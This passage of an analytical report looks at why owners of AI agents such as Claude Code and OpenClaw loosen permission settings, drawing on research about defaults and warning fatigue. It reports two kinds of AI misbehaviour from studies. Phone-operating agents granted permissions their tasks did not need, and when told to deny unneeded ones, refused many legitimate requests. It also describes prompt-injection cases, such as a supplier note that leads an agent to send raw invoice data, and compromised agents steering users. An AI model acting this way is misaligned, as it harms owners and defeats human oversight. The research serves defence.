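Claude Code is a good test of the first view because for a long time it started from the opposite setting, a manual mode in which users approve commands one by one. Anthropic explains that this mode is named `default` in the configuration. If people kept the settings they were given, most users should still have been approving commands this way in June 2026.

As noted above, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command. The default may still have had some effect, because the other 38% had done neither, though some of them may have been new or occasional users who had not yet seen enough prompts to be annoyed. Without a comparable group that started in bypass mode, nobody can say how many more people would have worked without prompts if Anthropic had made that the default.

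People may keep a default even when it costs them money, as the 401(k) study shows. The company added 50 cents for every dollar that longer-serving employees saved, up to 6% of pay. Many stayed at the default 3% after they qualified, which lost them half of the matching money available but didn't disrupt their daily lives.

People seem more likely to change a default when they can feel its drawbacks. In *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees* (2013), Zachary Brown, Nick Johnstone and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which they lowered the default temperature in some offices during winter. A one-degree cut reduced the average temperature people chose by more than a two-degree cut did. With the two-degree cut, more people were cold enough to change the setting.

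A permission prompt resembles the two-degree cut, since it interrupts users and reminds them that the setting exists. In Claude Code, users can also click in the prompt to stop being asked. Full access in OpenClaw is more like the 3% contribution. It carries a small chance of a serious loss, but until that happens the owner sees an agent that gets things done. Permissive defaults should therefore last much longer than restrictive ones, even if users are equally lazy about changing either.

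The local-only gateway default is restrictive, but most owners will probably keep it because it barely inconveniences them. They talk to the agent through Telegram or WhatsApp and don't need to reach the control page remotely. Owners who do need remote access have a reason to open the gateway, and some of the exposed instances in the internet scans are presumably theirs.

There is some evidence that OpenClaw owners attend to drawbacks they experience directly. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by people who described using OpenClaw between January 31 and April 26. For each post, they recorded what the writer cared about, which part of the agent this concerned and whether the writer was satisfied. The writers' concerns clustered more around conditions that users set before the agent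 starts work than around other parts of the agent. These conditions include what the agent may spend, what it can access and when it has to ask the user.

Only 35.3% of posts about how the agent metered its use of paid resources described the writer's needs as met, the lowest share for any topic. Owners are billed for these resources even if they have never thought about the settings. The study measures what people wrote about, not what they changed, and owners who never changed a setting had less reason to post. Still, the study is evidence against the strongest form of the first view, that owners hardly think about configuration at all.

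If OpenClaw made the cautious preset its default, the share of owners who kept it would probably fall between the shares who kept the defaults in the 401(k) plan and in Claude Code. Owners who only ask the agent questions would rarely notice the preset. But it blocks an unlisted command if nobody answers the prompt in time, so a job scheduled for 3 a.m. could fail because its owner was asleep. That owner would have a good reason to turn the preset off.

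## Second view: repeated prompts wear out attention, as on phones and in browsers

OpenClaw's cautious preset protects owners only if they read the permission prompts. According to the second view, owners eventually develop permission fatigue and stop reading them, so even careful people gradually loosen their settings.

Most of the evidence comes from Android phones and web browsers, and it covers a broader public than the data on coding agents. Psychologists call the underlying process habituation, a weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal. It is easy to misdiagnose because people also approve prompts for other reasons. They may read a prompt in full without understanding it, or they may have learned that such warnings are nearly always false alarms and be right to ignore most of them. Showing fewer prompts should help habituated users, but it does little for people who don't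 understand the prompts.

### A list that few people read

Android originally showed an app's permissions once, during installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Android's developers chose this design because they feared that "over-prompting the user causes the user to start saying 'OK'" to anything.

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether people read the list of permissions. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps, and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop. The researchers did not mention security. They asked participants to install a coupon app because all the top-ranked ones requested several permissions.

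In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed something. The coffee-shop results were similar. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could judge, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it was there. Two people in the last group thought the page was legal terms.

Three participants said they used to read the permissions but had stopped. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location, until so many did that she stopped worrying. These remarks are the study's most direct evidence of fatigue, but there are few of them, and fatigue can't account for the ten people who had never noticed the permissions list.

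Understanding was poor as well. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half the answers contained something correct. But people in the coffee shop also did badly when they explained the permissions of an app they already used, getting an average of 39% of their explanations right.

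Only nine of the 25 correctly answered whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge. One who got it wrong had some experience writing Android apps. He did not know whether texting needed its own permission, and guessed that two others on the list covered it. Felt and colleagues point out that users can work out what an app cannot do only if they know which permissions are missing from its list, and Android 2.2 had 134 permissions in total.

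People also overstated how cautious they were. In the survey, 57% said they had abandoned an installation because of its permissions. When the researchers asked 25 people for details in person, only five could describe a case, and two of those five had explained permissions very poorly.

### A prompt every 17 seconds

One alternative was to ask when an app used something sensitive, since the user could then see what the request was for. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, worked out how many prompts that would take. They gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week and logged each time an app used a protected resource. They recorded 27 million requests, many of them trivial, such as checks for an internet connection.

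The researchers then counted only the uses judged worth a prompt in earlier work, such as reading the phone's location, text messages or browser history. On an average day, apps made 11,598 of these requests per person, and 5,111 of them exposed sensitive data. Prompting users for only those 5,111 would mean 213 prompts an hour, or one every 17 seconds, day and night.

Nobody could answer that many, but participants cared about some of them. At the end of the week, they looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request. They would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. In just over half of the 149 cases, they thought the app had no need for the access. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

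Participants wanted to block 43% of requests from apps running out of sight, compared with 29% from apps they were using. But they were only answering a researcher's questions, so they didn't have to consider that blocking a real request might stop the app from working.

iPhones already used a compromise, which was to ask the first time an app wanted a certain kind of data and then remember the answer. Wijesekera and colleagues thought this was inadequate because about three quarters of all requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running. A person who shares a location while looking at a map may not expect the app to check it again at midnight.

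Android adopted much the same compromise with version 6.0 in 2015. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) traces later changes, including permissions that last for one use or only while the app is in use. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposed going further with a system that decides predictable requests itself and asks the user only when its prediction is uncertain.

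### How people answer on their own phones

Once Android began requesting permissions at the moment of use, researchers could study real decisions. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. An app on their phones asked for their reasons right after they allowed or denied a permission.

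Participants granted 84% of requests. They denied 23% of requests for the microphone but only 10% for the calendar, and often decided based on whether they thought the app should need the permission. A common reason for denying a request was that they could change their minds later. They felt comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted and may have granted the rest reluctantly.

*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) draws on about 36,000 decisions on app requests, made by 1,719 people in ten countries and territories. Each person took part for 30 days on their own phone. People were more than twice as likely to deny a request they had not expected. They denied 15.4% of requests that the app did not explain and 7.1% of those it did.

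That last gap may be partly due to how refusals are counted. Some apps show their own box explaining the request before Android shows its official prompt. If the user refuses there, the official prompt never appears and the refusal can go uncounted. The researchers recorded these boxes separately to gauge the effect.

Fatigue does not necessarily explain why people wanted to block 35% of requests in 2015 but denied only 16% in 2017. The 2015 figure includes hypothetical answers about apps running in the background, while the 2017 figure comes mostly from prompts about something the person was trying to do.

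Users' answers also differ by permission, which counts against pure reflex. Someone who taps "allow" without reading would treat the microphone and the calendar alike. Frequent approval can also reflect knowledge. About 29% of Cao and colleagues' participants who called themselves privacy-sensitive rarely denied anything, and they tended to be better at predicting which permissions an app would request.

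The newest phone research has focused more on the apps that request permission and the software that might respond for users than on users' own responses. *SCOPE* (2026) examined 600 mobile apps and found gaps in how openly they explain their requests. This matters because an explanation can reduce denials by informing people or by misleading them. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) notes that many apps still request permission without giving any context.

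A single approval can also cover more than the user saw. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) describes how an app on Android 16 can gain further permissions from a group without a new prompt. *PrivacyAssist* (2026) suggests that few people would notice. In its test of a privacy tool, only 19.2% of participants regularly checked their apps' permissions, though 44.2% said they were concerned about the collection of sensitive data.

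*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone and answer its permission pop-ups themselves. Some models granted permissions that their task did not require. Telling the agents to deny any permission that wasn't strictly necessary nearly eliminated the excess approvals, but the agents also refused many more legitimate requests. Models don't tire of pop-ups as people do, so a focus on finishing the task may cause careless approvals on its own. The same could be true of a person who just wants a coupon app.

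### Which browser warnings people heed

Browser warnings offer much larger numbers. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data that Chrome and Firefox collect from consenting users to study 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013. They measured the clickthrough rate, the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
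| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In ordinary browsing, most people heeded every kind of warning except Chrome's identity warning. Laboratory studies had led many security experts to believe that people ignore nearly all warnings, but in one such study, 46% of participants later said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

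Some warnings were accurate more often than others. Both browsers based their warnings about harmful and fake sites on a Google list with very few errors. The identity warning, or SSL warning, also appears when a site's owner has made a mistake with its certificate, the file that proves its identity, and the browser usually can't tell this from an attack. Earlier research had found false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular sites that used certificates. Many people who clicked through may have correctly judged that nothing was wrong.

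Chrome's users dismissed the identity warning twice as often as Firefox's users did, which is harder to explain. Chrome required one click to dismiss it and Firefox three, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that the extra clicks caused the difference. For harmful sites, Chrome required more clicks than Firefox, and its users still dismissed more warnings. Firefox's identity warning also looked sterner, with a picture of a policeman. Google then tested imagery, extra steps and styling in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, and a later redesign led more people to turn back.

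Up to 15 percentage points of the 37-point gap could come from differences in which warnings the researchers were able to count. On some important sites, such as PayPal, Chrome blocked the user outright, so those warnings did not enter its clickthrough rate. Firefox let users continue on most of these sites, and they were probably more careful there, which would lower its rate.

Firefox also remembered exceptions, while Chrome warned again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one suspicious site but visits another nine times despite the warning. Chrome shows ten warnings and records a clickthrough rate of 90%, while Firefox shows two and records 50% for the same behavior. Similarly, when a Claude Code user clicks "don't ask again" for a harmless command, later uses of that command no longer count as approvals. The approval rate Anthropic reports therefore depends partly on how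 many safe commands users had already exempted.

The best evidence of fatigue in these data comes from three versions of Chrome's identity warning:

| Problem with the certificate | Share of identity warnings | Clickthrough rate | Time within which about half had clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name does not match the site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
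| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

People dismissed the most common warning fastest and most often, as one would expect if repetition dulls attention. But a site with an unrecognised certificate issuer shows that warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, while an expired certificate is a surprise on a site that worked last week. The data also compare different warnings, rather than the same person's responses over time.

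Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. On Firefox, Linux users dismissed 34.8% of warnings about fake sites, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against a site that asks for a password. On Chrome, Linux users dismissed a smaller share of warnings about harmful sites than Windows users did.

### Habituation in the brain and in an app store

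To isolate habituation, researchers have to show the same people the same warning repeatedly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) did this while measuring brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

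*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) extended the test to five days. Fifteen people lay in a scanner each day and looked at warnings mixed with ordinary software images while a camera followed their eyes. The average number of points where their gaze rested fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to cancel the decline. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) also found that the pattern held across a workweek, and concluded that single-session experiments are a valid substitute for longer ones.

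People don't normally read warnings in a scanner. Participants saw 260 images a day for three seconds each and only had to rate how severe the warnings were, with no decision to make and nothing to lose.

The 2018 paper therefore includes a second experiment, which is probably the most useful one for thinking about agents. The researchers built an Android app store and told students that it belonged to someone else. Each weekday for three weeks, participants had to choose, install and rank three apps. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were off limits: charging the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording sound at any time and selling the user's browsing data. Participants had to pass a quiz on these four before they started, and the instructions said they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

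The 102 students included in the analysis saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings per weekday. They refused 87% of the risky apps at first and 64% by the end of the three weeks.

Boredom and false alarms are both plausible explanations for the drop. Refusing an app meant finding another, and because the researchers had checked every app, anyone who installed a "dangerous" one saw no harm come of it. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, because the students had passed the quiz and afterwards still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7, compared with 2 for the harmless ones.

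The experiment randomly assigned users to two groups. The refusal rate fell from 87% to 55% in the group whose warning always looked the same, but only to 76% in the group whose warning kept changing its appearance. Boredom and harmless apps should have affected both groups about equally, so the 21-point difference at the end is good evidence that an unchanging appearance itself wears down attention. The remaining 11-point fall could have any of these causes. Some of the changing warnings were also more striking, with animation for example, but the two groups started out equally careful.

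Vance and colleagues got this result with fewer than five warnings a day, more than a third of them about risky apps. So people can become habituated to prompts even when they see only a few a day and a sizable share of those concern real risks.

### What carries over to agents

In the app store, people stopped heeding the permission box even though the permissions listed in it changed from one app to the next, because the box itself looked the same. An agent's permission prompt also shows new commands in a familiar box, and the owner may stop paying attention to it long before seeing every kind of command it can contain.

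An agent's prompts are harder to understand than a phone's. Cao and colleagues count 11 groups of permissions that an Android user has to grant explicitly, such as location, camera and microphone. Anyone can learn a list that short, but an agent can propose any command, and its owner may never see the same one twice. Even a familiar command name such as `find` can mislead. Most people in the 2011 studies could not explain Android's permissions, even though the wording stayed the same.

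A fixed list of permissions also lets a phone ask once and remember the answer. Permission to use the microphone covers only the microphone, whatever the app later does with the sound. Permission to run a command has no such limit, so an agent must either ask repeatedly, which invites habituation, or apply one approval to many different commands, as the broad Python rules in Claude Code do.

Phone users were also good at noticing requests that didn't fit the app, such as an alarm clock's request for their location. A personal agent has a broader purpose. If it handles someone's mail, calendar and shopping, a request to read a message or send a file rarely looks out of place, even when the instruction came from a stranger's email. Owners who get the prompt on their phones, where they can't see what the agent is doing, have even less information to judge it by.

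Agents' permission prompts are unlikely to match the success of browser warnings about harmful sites, because those warnings appear only when something is almost certainly wrong, while permission prompts interrupt ordinary work. Suppose an owner sees 30 prompts a day and one request a year is dangerous. An owner who approves everything will be right about 99.99% of the time, so even someone who is alert and understands the prompts could stop reading them. Cutting the prompts to one a day would make each easier to read carefully, but 364 of the year's 365 requests would still be harmless.

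## Whether the same happens with approval prompts in AI agents

If approval prompts wear people out, the effect should appear among developers who use coding agents, because they see so many. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. The company thinks many users now approve by reflex, without reading.

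The rise from 93% to 97% may have happened because the agent got better at proposing sensible commands, not because users became more tired. A change in counting may also explain it, since Anthropic hasn't said whether it counted the same way both times.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether people read the requests. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, someone who reads and correctly judges every request will approve 97%, and so will someone who reads none and refuses three at random.

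To measure attention, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous and how often users refused them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which shows that they are able to say no, but people can reject a plan for many reasons besides safety.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic then ran a test in which it knew the right answer. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured.

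Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with what automatic review did with the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and two of the four combinations, and the other two follow by subtraction:

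| | Automatic review blocked it | Automatic review let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while automatic review stopped 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way.

Suppose a developer gets 3,000 approval prompts a month, about 100 a day, and three of them are dangerous. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the developer would approve 2.6 of the three on average, and would stop all three in only about one month out of 400. Automatic review, which catches 89%, would let through about one every three months.

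The approval rate would show almost none of this. A developer who refused exactly the three dangerous requests out of 3,000 would approve 99.9% of prompts, and one who missed most of them would approve 99.99%. Real users refuse 3%, or 90 out of 3,000, so if only three are dangerous, at least 87 of the refusals must have some other reason, such as a command that looks pointless.

The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous, the same inattentive developer would approve a dangerous one about once every three years.

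### How much of the failure is fatigue

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits the fatigue explanation. But the early result matters at least as much, because testers approved about 83% of those dangerous commands before the session had much time to tire them.

Some testers may have been habituated to approval prompts before the test. The app-store experiment showed that people can stop heeding a warning over weeks, and a developer who has clicked through Claude Code prompts at work for months may do the same in a test. Anthropic gives no breakdown by experience with agents, so it is hard to say how much of the 83% this could explain.

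The testers may have been less cautious about granting permissions because the machine and the code weren't theirs. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82.2% of 107 software practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The 13.6% may therefore be too low for people working on their own files.

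Having nothing to lose can't easily explain the fall, though, because a tester who didn't care about the machine had as little reason to care at the fifth prompt as at the sixtieth. Being unable to tell what a command did can't easily explain it either, for the same reason.

Automatic review kept about the same block rate however long the session had run, which suggests that late commands were no harder to catch than early ones, at least for a model. But after 50 prompts, a tester has seen the agent do a lot of sensible things and may want to finish. Growing trust and impatience would both lower the catch rate, and neither is quite the same as habituation.

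Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall comes from comparing different people, not the same person early and late. Someone who reads every prompt slowly may finish the session without seeing 50, while someone who clicks through quickly gets there easily, so some of the late group may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, or how many testers were in each group.

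The objection about motive also applies to the fall, because Anthropic published the results in the same announcement as its figures on settings, to argue for automatic review. It gave no examples of the commands, so readers can't judge how clear the danger was.

The result is also hard to apply to hobbyists, who know less about commands but probably see far fewer prompts. The participants were professional testers according to Anthropic's text, and developers according to a chart caption that Willison reproduces.

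### Catching threats when people expect them

Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have repeated the experiment. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) only simulates reviewer fatigue, and names a study of real reviewers as the next step.

The closest thing to a replication is a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Some of the commands would steal passwords or wipe the disk. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 runs of the game and 409,000 decisions. Players caught about two thirds of the threats, nearly five times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

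The main difference is probably that the players were looking for threats. The game included a warning, and about 34% of the commands they saw were dangerous. Many of Anthropic's testers might have recognised the dangerous command if they had expected one, although the two sets of commands were different. Suspicion can also lead people to block harmless commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, though it only deletes files that the project can rebuild.

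The game is weak evidence about fatigue. Players improved over the first few commands and missed more threats towards the end, but a run averaged only about ten decisions, and by the end they were also running out of time. The threat they missed most often is more informative. Players approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, although the log just above the prompt showed that the command would send data to an outside address. The command looks routine, so anyone who read only the command had no reason to refuse it.

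### Careful people who lack the facts

A prompt can also leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send the file. The auditor is the right recipient and the file name looks ordinary.

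Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The 20 people who got a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. They took a median of 16 seconds per decision, so they were hardly clicking by reflex. Another 20 people, who also saw the original instruction and how the agent's earlier steps led to the request, approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests. The groups were small, but fatigue is unlikely to explain such a wide gap after only 12 requests.

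People can overlook trouble even when they haven't faced a series of prompts. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people each do three tasks with agents the researchers had secretly compromised. One agent inflated a travel company's price to steer the user to a competitor. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. An alert that interrupted the work raised this to 25.0%. People with advanced technical expertise did slightly worse than the rest. Li and colleagues blame the low rates on absorption in the task, which can set in within minutes. The study measured noticing, not approval, so its percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

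### People outside the software industry

The best data on non-experts comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan recruited Americans online who didn't work in software and had them supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach.

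The group approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones, or about 73% of all prompts. People outside the software industry can evidently refuse many prompts when many of them overreach.

They also distinguished between requests. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Eleven or twelve people approved each of the other five requests, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

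Yan's participants stopped about 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but this doesn't mean non-experts supervise agents better than developers do. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, such as "buy a $25 airport lounge pass", which is easier to judge than a line of code. Overreach was also common, at seven prompts in 18, and the participants had no money or messages of their own at stake. The session took about 11 minutes, so it could not show how the same people would answer after a month.

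### Months of prompts

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One developer complained that reading every request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

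More than three quarters (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, they still pay attention to some prompts. But people tend to overstate their caution, as the Android studies found, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that should have stood out. Participants in a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reported less caution. Only three of the 16 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them.

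Usage records also show that users loosen control with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Fatigue would explain that pattern, but not why experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. This again compares different people, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

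Accident reports suggest that tired users and uninformative prompts both lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information to judge the effect. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs any code hidden in the script. Since the reports cover only accidents, these counts can't show how often either problem leads to harm.

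### OpenClaw owners

No known study has measured how OpenClaw owners answer permission prompts or whether they grow careless. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) lists consent fatigue as a threat and describes owners who click "agree" by habit. It assumes that OpenClaw agents often ask for confirmation, but by default they run commands on the owner's machine without asking.

Owners who never changed OpenClaw's full-access default have never seen its command approval prompts, so they can't have grown tired of them. Fatigue could explain why an owner who switched to the cautious preset went back to full access a month later. It could also affect owners who were already tired of prompts from a coding agent when they started using OpenClaw. But it can't explain why a hobbyist whose first agent came with full access has kept that setting.

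## Third view: users knowingly trade safety for usefulness

Perhaps that hobbyist kept full access because it is useful. The third view is that many owners know roughly what could go wrong and accept it, because an agent with little access can't do much. One Reddit user quoted by Ma and colleagues had OpenClaw build a script that pays for parking at the times when the user used to get tickets. The script needs a way to pay and has to run unattended, so an owner who refused either would be safer but couldn't use it.

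This view also explains why some agents have access that the defaults don't give them. A new OpenClaw installation can run any command, but the owner usually has to connect a mailbox, a calendar or a debit card separately. An owner whose agent has access to all three probably took several deliberate steps to set that up.

### When ignoring security advice is rational

The argument is older than AI agents. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sound economic decision. Everyone who follows the advice has to put in effort, usually every day, but the advice helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

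Suppose a fraction *p* of users fall victim to an attack each year, and each victim suffers harm *H*. Advice that lowers the fraction by Δ*p* saves the average user Δ*p* × *H* a year, and following it makes sense only if the effort is less than that saving. In Herley's example, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average is six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would waste people's time if following it took longer than this daily average.

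The tradeoff looks just as bad with real numbers for phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into giving away their passwords. Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss was about 2.2 minutes per user a year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Security experts tend to describe the harm to a victim, which in this case is about 270 times the average harm per user.

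The same calculation works for permission prompts. An owner who gets 30 a day and spends ten seconds on each will spend about 30 hours a year reading them. If a disastrous command would take 100 hours to fix, reading the prompts saves time only if it prevents a disaster at least once every three years or so. If the owner caught only 13.6% of disastrous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, reading would save time only if the agent proposed more than two such commands a year. This excludes the time the agent spends waiting for an answer.

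But Herley had an estimate of how many people fell victim to phishing, and no comparable estimate exists for OpenClaw. Herley considered such estimates essential for designing good advice. Without one, an owner who decides that prompts aren't worth reading may be right, but is guessing.

Bank customers also had protection that agent owners may lack. Herley notes that American rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if they reported it within two days. A refund can't restore a deleted mailbox, and a bank might not accept that a payment was unauthorised if the customer's own agent made it.

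The argument is also much weaker against precautions that an owner takes only once. If 1% of owners a year suffered a 100-hour disaster, the average loss would be one hour a year. Setting up a separate account for the agent might take an hour, which the owner would recover in about a year if the account removed the risk. So an owner could reasonably refuse to read 30 prompts a day and still have no good reason to skip the separate account.

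### What OpenClaw owners write about

Ma and colleagues' study of Reddit posts is the best available source on what OpenClaw owners care about, and so on whether they actually reason this way. The researchers started with 1.1 million posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw or one of its earlier names. They used a language model to screen these for first-hand experience. They then had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, pick one excerpt from each remaining post and record which of 21 human values was at stake and whether the excerpt described that value as met. These steps left 73,093 posts for the main analysis.

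Six people, working in pairs, checked the model's labels for 400 posts. They agreed with its choice of value 94.3% of the time. However, they saw the model's answer before giving their own, which makes agreement more likely, and the researchers had used the same 400 posts to develop their definitions. The model scored only 0.635 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common values equally. The figures are therefore fairly trustworthy for common values but not for rare ones.

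Autonomy was the most common value, at 19.9% of posts, followed by dependability at 19.8% and affordability at 14.0%. Autonomy here means users' ability to pursue their own goals, which they do by handing work to the agent. In about 85% of the posts on autonomy, users described it as met. Only about a tenth of all posts were mainly about security, privacy or other values connected with what the agent is allowed to access.

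These numbers fit the third view, but they don't establish it. They show that owners write more about the agent's usefulness than about the harm it could do them. An owner who had weighed the risk of prompt injection and accepted it might write an enthusiastic post about autonomy, but so might one who had never heard of prompt injection.

The posts themselves are more informative. One researcher read 240 excerpts and found that people kept giving their agents more access. A user with no coding knowledge wanted OpenClaw to open programs and search the web, "actually doing work autonomously". Another was arranging a phone number and a debit card for the agent. People who described what they had gained often mentioned free time rather than better results. However, the finding about access comes from about 40 of the excerpts, and the researchers didn't count how many owners had widened their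 agent's access and how many had reduced it.

Other owners had clearly thought about the risk. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another ran OpenClaw on a rented Amazon server to keep it away from personal files, and a third created a separate virtual machine for each agent. They decided what to expose and then let the agent work, as people making a considered trade would. But they chose limited access, so they are poor examples of people who knowingly choose wide permissions.

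### Limits are fine, interruptions are not

Ma and colleagues found that owners reacted very differently to three kinds of control. A gate is a boundary the owner sets once, a record lets the owner check afterwards what the agent did, and a request needs an answer while the agent is working. Owners were generally happy with gates and records. One owner's agent handled outreach for guest posts and, following instructions given in advance, pushed back on a topic outside the owner's expertise. Another owner kept a single rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human". That rule still requires a decision for each message, but at a point the owner chose and expects.

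Approval requests annoyed people most when they concerned something the user had already decided, or came when nobody could answer them. One owner wanted to know how to stop a Mac mini from asking permission for things the owner had just told it to do. Another was using a machine without a screen, where the approval boxes never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step. A third came back to a job that should have been finished and found it waiting for approval of something already on the allowed list.

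The language model labelled 1,914 posts as being about the work of supervising the agent, and the value at stake was met in only 29.4% of them, compared with 67.7% of posts about whether the agent completed its task. The 29.4% isn't a satisfaction rate for permission prompts, because people have little reason to write about supervision that went smoothly, and the category also covers chores such as keeping a remote server running. In posts about approval steps and other points where a user can intervene, the value was also met 67.7% of the time. Owners seem to mind the work of supervision more than the idea of being able to intervene.

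An owner who turns off permission prompts may therefore be sensibly avoiding interruptions, without wanting an agent that can do anything. OpenClaw's allowlist mode and sandbox both limit the agent without constant prompts. Someone who gives the agent full access instead must want it to be able to do more, be unaware of these options, or find them too much trouble to set up, and only the first reason fits the third view.

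### From approving each step to watching the work

Claude Code users also loosen control as they gain experience, and Anthropic believes many do so for good reasons. The figures The Decoder reported come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). As users gained experience, full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

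Anthropic argues that the two trends go together because experienced users supervise differently. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and so rarely needs to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run has to watch it and step in when it goes wrong.

Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models and the program were also improving during those months, so staff may have supervised the agent less because its work got better, rather than the reverse.

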